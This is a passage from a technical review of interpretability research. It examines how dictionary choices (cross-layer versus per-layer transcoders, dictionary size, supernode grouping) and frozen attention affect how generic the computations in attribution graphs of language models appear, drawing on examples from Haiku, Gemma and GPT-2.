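Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, ignore descriptions when they form groups. They trace individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and give each one two profiles: how much each word of the prompt contributes to its activation, and how much it raises or lowers each candidate answer. If two neurons have an input similarity of $a$ and an output similarity of $c$ on a prompt, their combined similarity is

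$$s = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

with negative similarities counted as zero. Two neurons that respond to the same words ($a = 0.9$) but have little in common in their effects ($c = 0.1$) score only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. The program averages $s$ over the prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph and then divides the neurons into clusters.

On the Dallas question, switching off a cluster called "capital city first token" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas" (93% probability). This closely matches what happened in Haiku without its "say a capital" group. Switching off a "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The hand-made diagrams keep Dallas and Texas apart, but this cluster combines them, which would hide the difference in reuse between them. Arora and colleagues choose the number of clusters by hand,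 using 64 here, and a smaller number would presumably merge more groups like these.

The features available to sort also depend on what the graph explains. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built two attribution graphs for each prompt in Gemma-2-2B, one explaining the next token and the other an internal measure of a concept such as toxicity. Removing the features found only in the next-token graphs changed the token in at least 92% of cases but hardly affected the concept measure. A feature that represents toxicity across many tasks could therefore be missing from an ordinary next-token graph, and no method of grouping would recover it.

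## Changing the dictionary that defines the features

Before researchers draw an attribution graph, they must choose how many features the transcoder can learn, how strongly to penalise active features and which layers each feature can write to. These choices do not change the language model, but each can change how generic the graph looks.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrower features replace one broad feature as a dictionary grows. Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of this on their twelve "during" prompts, where the "say X" features seemed to become less general as the CLT got larger. They give no figures for this trend.

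Suppose a small dictionary has one "say 'during'" feature that fires on all twelve prompts, while a larger dictionary has four such features that fire on three prompts each. If a feature must fire on at least half of the prompts to count as generic, this step is entirely generic with the first dictionary and entirely bespoke with the second, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

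Splitting can also lead to feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because narrower features cover them instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty encourages this because a New York feature can also encode the information that New York is a US city. The general feature can then stay off, so one fewer feature is active.

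Absorption makes shared steps harder to find. The model might represent Dallas and New York as US cities in the same way, but a prompt about Dallas would activate the "US city" feature and a prompt about New York would not. Comparing the two graphs would then suggest that the model treats the cities differently.

Smaller dictionaries might have less of this problem, but they capture less of what the model computes. The CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Haiku had from 300,000 to 30 million features, and the larger ones had lower reconstruction errors and, by two automated measures, more interpretable features. Someone who picks a dictionary by these standards will therefore tend to pick one with narrow features.

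It can be hard to tell whether a set of narrow features comes from the model or from the dictionary. In a joint report on the state of circuit research in 2025, Lindsey and colleagues describe how models find a rhyme for "bent". Some of the active features promote words that end in "-nt", others promote words with "-en" or "-es", and a few are specific to "-ent". The model may combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split a single rhyming step into several features.

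### Regrouping features by hand

Grouping features into supernodes reverses some of the splitting. If a researcher puts the four invented "during" features into one supernode, it fires on all twelve prompts and is generic again. But the researcher has to decide which features belong together. Ameisen and colleagues group features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar connections, depending on which similarity matters for their claim.

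Whether the model reuses the group of three "Digital" features in the acronym graph depends on how the researcher defines the group. Only the first letter of "Digital" affects the acronym, so one could reasonably call the group "Digital" or "a word that starts with D". The first name sounds bespoke, while the second sounds like something the model could use in thousands of acronyms. However, all three features respond to the word "digital", so the group would need other features to cover an acronym containing "Data".

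The choice of grouping isn't entirely arbitrary. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Interventions can also expose a bad grouping. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the names of hand-picked features, none of their entity swaps worked. But groupings at several levels of generality could pass these tests, and each would give a different generic share.

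### Dictionaries with several levels

A more systematic remedy would be a dictionary that contains both broad and narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues think this is probably necessary because people want different levels of detail at different times. They mention Matryoshka sparse autoencoders as a proposal that may help.

A Matryoshka dictionary consists of nested parts, each containing the smaller ones. During training, every part, from the smallest up to the full dictionary, has to reconstruct the model's activations by itself. The smallest part might have room for a "US city" feature but not for a feature for each city. Its "US city" feature then has to cover New York as well, because that part has no narrower feature that does.

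A prompt about New York could then activate both a broad feature and a narrow one. Suppose a conventional dictionary gives a "New York" feature 20 units of influence, while a Matryoshka dictionary gives 12 units to "US city" and 8 to "New York". Changing the dictionary would then move 60% of this step's influence from a narrow feature to a broad one. The split would depend on the sizes the researchers chose for the nested parts, so a hierarchy would make the broad features visible but would not establish how much of the graph is generic.

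Another proposal, the meta-SAE, breaks features that have already been trained into components they share. It could identify a component common to the four "during" features without anyone grouping them by hand. The published Haiku graphs use neither method, so their broad categories still come mostly from supernodes.

### One Copenhagen feature or seven

The type of transcoder matters as well as its size. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT's average path was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for PLTs, largely because the CLT collapsed chains of similar features. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) names such duplicated features as one reason attribution graphs grow to hundreds of nodes.

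Repeating information across layers may help the model preserve it. In many language models, the residual stream gets exponentially larger from layer to layer, and each layer rescales the stream before reading it. Information from an early layer therefore becomes a smaller share of the stream unless later layers amplify it. With PLTs, each layer that amplifies "Copenhagen" can have its own feature for this. With a CLT, one feature is enough because it can write to all the later layers.

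Switching from a CLT to a PLT can considerably change the share of nodes counted as generic. Suppose a CLT graph has one Copenhagen feature, one Denmark feature, a "say a country" feature and a feature for analogies. The last two don't concern any particular place, so one might call the graph 50% generic. If the PLT graph has seven Copenhagen features and is otherwise the same, the figure falls to two in ten, or 20%. If the model instead amplified "say a country" seven times, the figure would rise to 80%. Weighting nodes by influence would still count the repeated feature more than once.

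Collapsing the chain seems better if all seven features do the same job. But a CLT can also hide steps that differ. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues note that the CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT graph misrepresents how the model works.

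PLTs have the opposite weakness, because a single missing feature can break a long chain. In the PLT graph for the "telephone" prompt, only 37% of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt, compared with 61% in the CLT graph. A generic share computed from the PLT features would therefore describe much less of the computation.

### A calculation that loses its middle step

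Besides merging repeated features, a CLT can remove an intermediate step that the model actually performs. To test this, researchers built a tiny network and set its weights by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1, and computes ($a$ XOR $b$) AND ($c$ XOR $d$), which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$.

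The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. The sum $e + f$ is therefore 1 when the first pair differs and 0 otherwise, and $g + h$ does the same for the second pair. The second layer combines the results:

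$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 if not.

The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The PLT for the second layer read only the intermediate values $e$ to $h$, as the real network does. The CLT had no active features in the second layer. Instead, eight first-layer features computed the intermediate values and the final answer directly from the inputs. Four of these each responded to one of the four complete input combinations for which the answer is yes, and the other four each responded when one of the pairs matched.

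A neuron in the original network that detects a difference between $a$ and $b$ could also help compute "either pair differs" or "only the first pair differs". A feature for the complete combination (1, −1, 1, −1) has far fewer uses. The CLT therefore represents a calculation with shared intermediate steps as something close to a table of answers, and a reader of its graph would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised the answers.

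The CLT's training encourages this. The sparsity penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. A feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 has a concatenated length of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, whereas two features with one such vector each have a total of 2. The penalty is therefore smaller when an active early feature also writes to a later layer than when a second feature activates there.

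But the example is so small that a lookup table needs unusually few features. With two pairs, the network needs four neurons to detect the differences, and a table needs four features for the combinations that give a yes. With ten pairs, the network would need 20 such neurons and the table $2^{10}$, or 1,024, features. The researchers accept that lookup tables may be infeasible for more complex calculations, in which case a CLT would have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

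### Does this happen in language models?

The same researchers looked for signs of this bias in real models. When they trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 Small, the CLT had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas the PLTs had a similar number in every layer. In the CLT graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers, while in the PLT graphs they came fairly evenly from all layers.

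We would expect this if CLTs skip intermediate steps, but also if they correctly merge repeated features. A Copenhagen feature in the first layer that replaces seven others would shift contributions to that layer without hiding anything important.

Comparing two graphs for the same sentence reveals more. The MIT licence, a standard text included with a lot of software, lists rights to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma-2-2B has memorised this text and predicts "sell" after "and/or". In the PLT graph, one group of features promotes forms of the word "sell", and another promotes present-tense verbs in general. The verb features respond to the grammar of the list, so the model seems to combine general knowledge of English with a memorised correction towards "sell".

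In the CLT graph, the features that promote "sell" get most of their input from features in the first two layers that represent particular words or fire almost everywhere. The researchers could not find any counterpart to the verb group. This graph suggests that the model has simply memorised the text.

The verb features seem to affect the model's output. They fired where expected on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect with a licence the researchers had made up. This is good evidence that the CLT missed a generic part of the computation, but weaker evidence that CLTs do so systematically, since it comes from one sentence. The researchers acknowledge that, without knowing the true mechanism, they can't rule out that the CLT graph is right and some of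 the structure in the PLT graph is an artifact.

One researcher pointed out that the licence example might only show that this CLT lacks one feature. The researchers who presented the example replied that the training objective favours such omissions, and that they were working on more examples. Another researcher had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with a penalty applied to each decoder vector separately, so that features writing to many layers no longer received a reduced penalty. The number of active features still varied between layers about as much as before, so the reduced penalty may not be the main reason that active features are concentrated in early layers.

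Neither type of transcoder was clearly better in Ameisen and colleagues' own tests. When they perturbed 18L and its local replacement model, CLTs and PLTs matched the direction of 18L's response about equally well. The PLTs were somewhat more accurate one layer after the perturbation, but with the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster over the following layers. The largest CLTs were slightly less faithful than the smaller ones, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

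A more direct test would be to interrupt what one layer passes to the next. If several layers only repeat "Copenhagen", the model should still work when one of them doesn't receive the previous one's output. If a later layer turns an intermediate result into something new, the answer should change. In the tiny network, cutting the connection between the layers breaks the calculation, which shows that the middle step is real.

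A bias towards skipping steps affects some earlier findings more than others. The "Texas" step in Haiku's Dallas graph remains credible, because it appeared despite any such bias and swapping it changed the answer. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is less certain, because it could partly stand for steps that the CLT skipped. The bias could also help explain why the medical graphs have no step for comparing diagnoses.

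### Features that work for one year

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a CLT on a task whose mechanism researchers had already studied. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to predict a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had found neurons that, for a wide range of starting years, promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

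Goodfire made an attribution graph for this one sentence and picked out its most influential features. It then varied the starting year and measured how much each feature directly promoted each possible answer. It also looked at where the features fire in ordinary text. Four of them show how much the features differ:

| Answers promoted | Starting years | Where it fires in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
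| Above about 15 | Little dependence on the starting year | Before the largest number in a sequence, including prices and measurements |
| 10 to about 30 | 6 to 14 | Before larger numbers in this range |
| Around 11 | Only 11 | Before numbers under 30, in dates, timestamps and forum posts |
| Even numbers | Odd years | Between opposites, such as on "and" in "pros and cons" |

The first feature looks generic both in the task and in ordinary text. The third looks like an entry in a lookup table when only the starting year changes, but its range in ordinary text is much wider. Goodfire can't explain the difference but suggests that studying a feature in isolation may miss how features work together. The feature for even numbers is perhaps the most widely reusable of the four, although it doesn't help find a later year.

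Goodfire suspects that many more features like the second exist for other starting years. The model would then have a general ability to choose a later year, but the CLT would represent it as separate special cases. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably results from how sparse transcoders learn to represent computations. They have a similar concern about addition, where transcoders may "shatter" a smooth geometric structure into separate lookup features because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

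The dictionary may not be the only reason Goodfire's features are narrow. Hanna, Liu and Variengien selected neurons using many prompts, which favours neurons that contribute for many starting years. Goodfire selected features using only the year 1711, so a feature that works only for 11 had a good chance of being included. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might reveal a cleaner circuit, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the narrowness would remain.

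### Comparing dictionaries on GPT-2

The joint report compared several types of transcoder on GPT-2 using 260 prompts. Its main measure was the replacement score, calculated here from all the features rather than from selected groups. CLTs generally scored higher than PLTs with about the same number of parameters, though not dramatically.

The PLTs had four times as many features as the CLT because they were matched on number of parameters, and each CLT feature has a decoder vector for every later layer. The type and size of the dictionary therefore changed together. If larger dictionaries have narrower features, the difference in size alone could change the count of generic features.

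Lindsey and colleagues also tested transcoders with a skip connection, which carries some information from the MLP's input to its output without using features. These transcoders reproduced the MLPs more accurately but didn't get better replacement scores on GPT-2. A skip connection also creates a new problem for counting, because it moves part of the computation out of the features.

Finally, the report recommends training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. This gives a better trade-off between completeness and simplicity. But two graphs with the same number of nodes could then contain different features, depending on how much of the simplification happened in training rather than pruning. A replacement score can't show which graph has the right share of generic features, because it measures how much the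 features explain, not how many tasks they serve.

### What frozen attention hides

Switching between CLTs and PLTs doesn't make attention more visible, so the most general part of a computation can still be missing from the nodes, as with the heads that carry a rhyme. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and the output, and all of these nodes are about that one name.

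The missing part is the mechanism that directs attention back to "Sally". Language models often use induction, in which an attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. The same mechanism could complete "Aunt Sally", "Captain Ahab" or a repeated line of code. But a count of nodes would omit it and include mostly features for Sally.

Frozen attention can hide bespoke steps as well as generic ones. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, labelled A, B and C. The graph attributes the answer "B" mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)". The same feature could appear for any question whose answer is B, so this graph looks highly generic. But it leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct, which requires a specific historical fact as well as a way of selecting the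 right option.

### Tracing attention through pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a way to recover some of these steps. An attention head gives each earlier position a score and draws more information from positions with higher scores. The score depends on the activations at two positions: the one that is looking back, called the query, and the one it might look at, called the key. If both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

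$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{\,q}\, a_j^{\,k} \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i^{\,q}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query, $a_j^{\,k}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions that represent the two features. The matrix $W_{QK}$ contains the head's learned weights. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the bracketed term equals 0.5, this pair adds 3 to the score.

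The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge. This would be very difficult with transcoders, because the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The features in these graphs come from a different kind of dictionary, and their connections through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the graphs' node counts aren't comparable with the earlier counts.

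For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovered two steps. First, some heads copy "Aunt" onto the word "Sally", where a new feature records that the previous word was "Aunt". These heads respond to the pairing of a "first name" feature with a "title before a name" feature. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' scores, Haiku suggested typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

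Induction in this prompt therefore seems less generic than in the textbook description. A rule that only repeats what followed a word earlier wouldn't need any information about aunts. But when the name was "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads also matched "Mary" with a feature for the word after "Mary", which is much closer to the textbook rule. The model seems to use general and more specific matches at the same time.

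For the question about the war, the heads favour positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and activating them on another option shifted Haiku's answer. This part of the mechanism could work for questions on any subject. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on more specific ones, for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide much of how the model connects the two.

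Kamath and colleagues also returned to the French prompt asking for the opposite of "small". A limited set of attention heads carries information from features for "small" to features for "large", guided partly by "opposite" features at the query position. Suppressing the "opposite" features made Haiku output synonyms such as "faible" instead. The earlier graph showed an edge from "small" to "large" but did not explain why the model inverted the meaning.

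The clearest example of reuse came from questions about whether a statement is correct. Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found "concordance" heads that attend more strongly when the two ideas match, and "discordance" heads that attend more strongly when they conflict. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "yes" to "no". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and then compare the two colours.

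The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Bananas and sums have little in common, so this suggests that the heads perform a general operation, which an ordinary attribution graph would show only as edges between features for colours, fruit or numbers. But the published interventions covered only the banana question. For the sums, the evidence is that the heads attended as expected and that the pairs of features pushed the heads' scores in the right direction. Kamath and colleagues say more work is needed to find out which other properties the heads can check.

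The method explains only part of the attention step. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among positions, so a full account would also have to explain why it didn't attend to other positions, and the researchers still have to search for those effects by hand. Changing the "Sally" answer also required intervening on about 3% to 10% of the heads, partly because other heads seem to compensate when some stop attending. One general operation may therefore consist of many small contributions, and counting each head separately could make it look as fragmented as a split feature. In 2026, Draye and colleagues still listed frozen attention as a limitation of their software for making these graphs.
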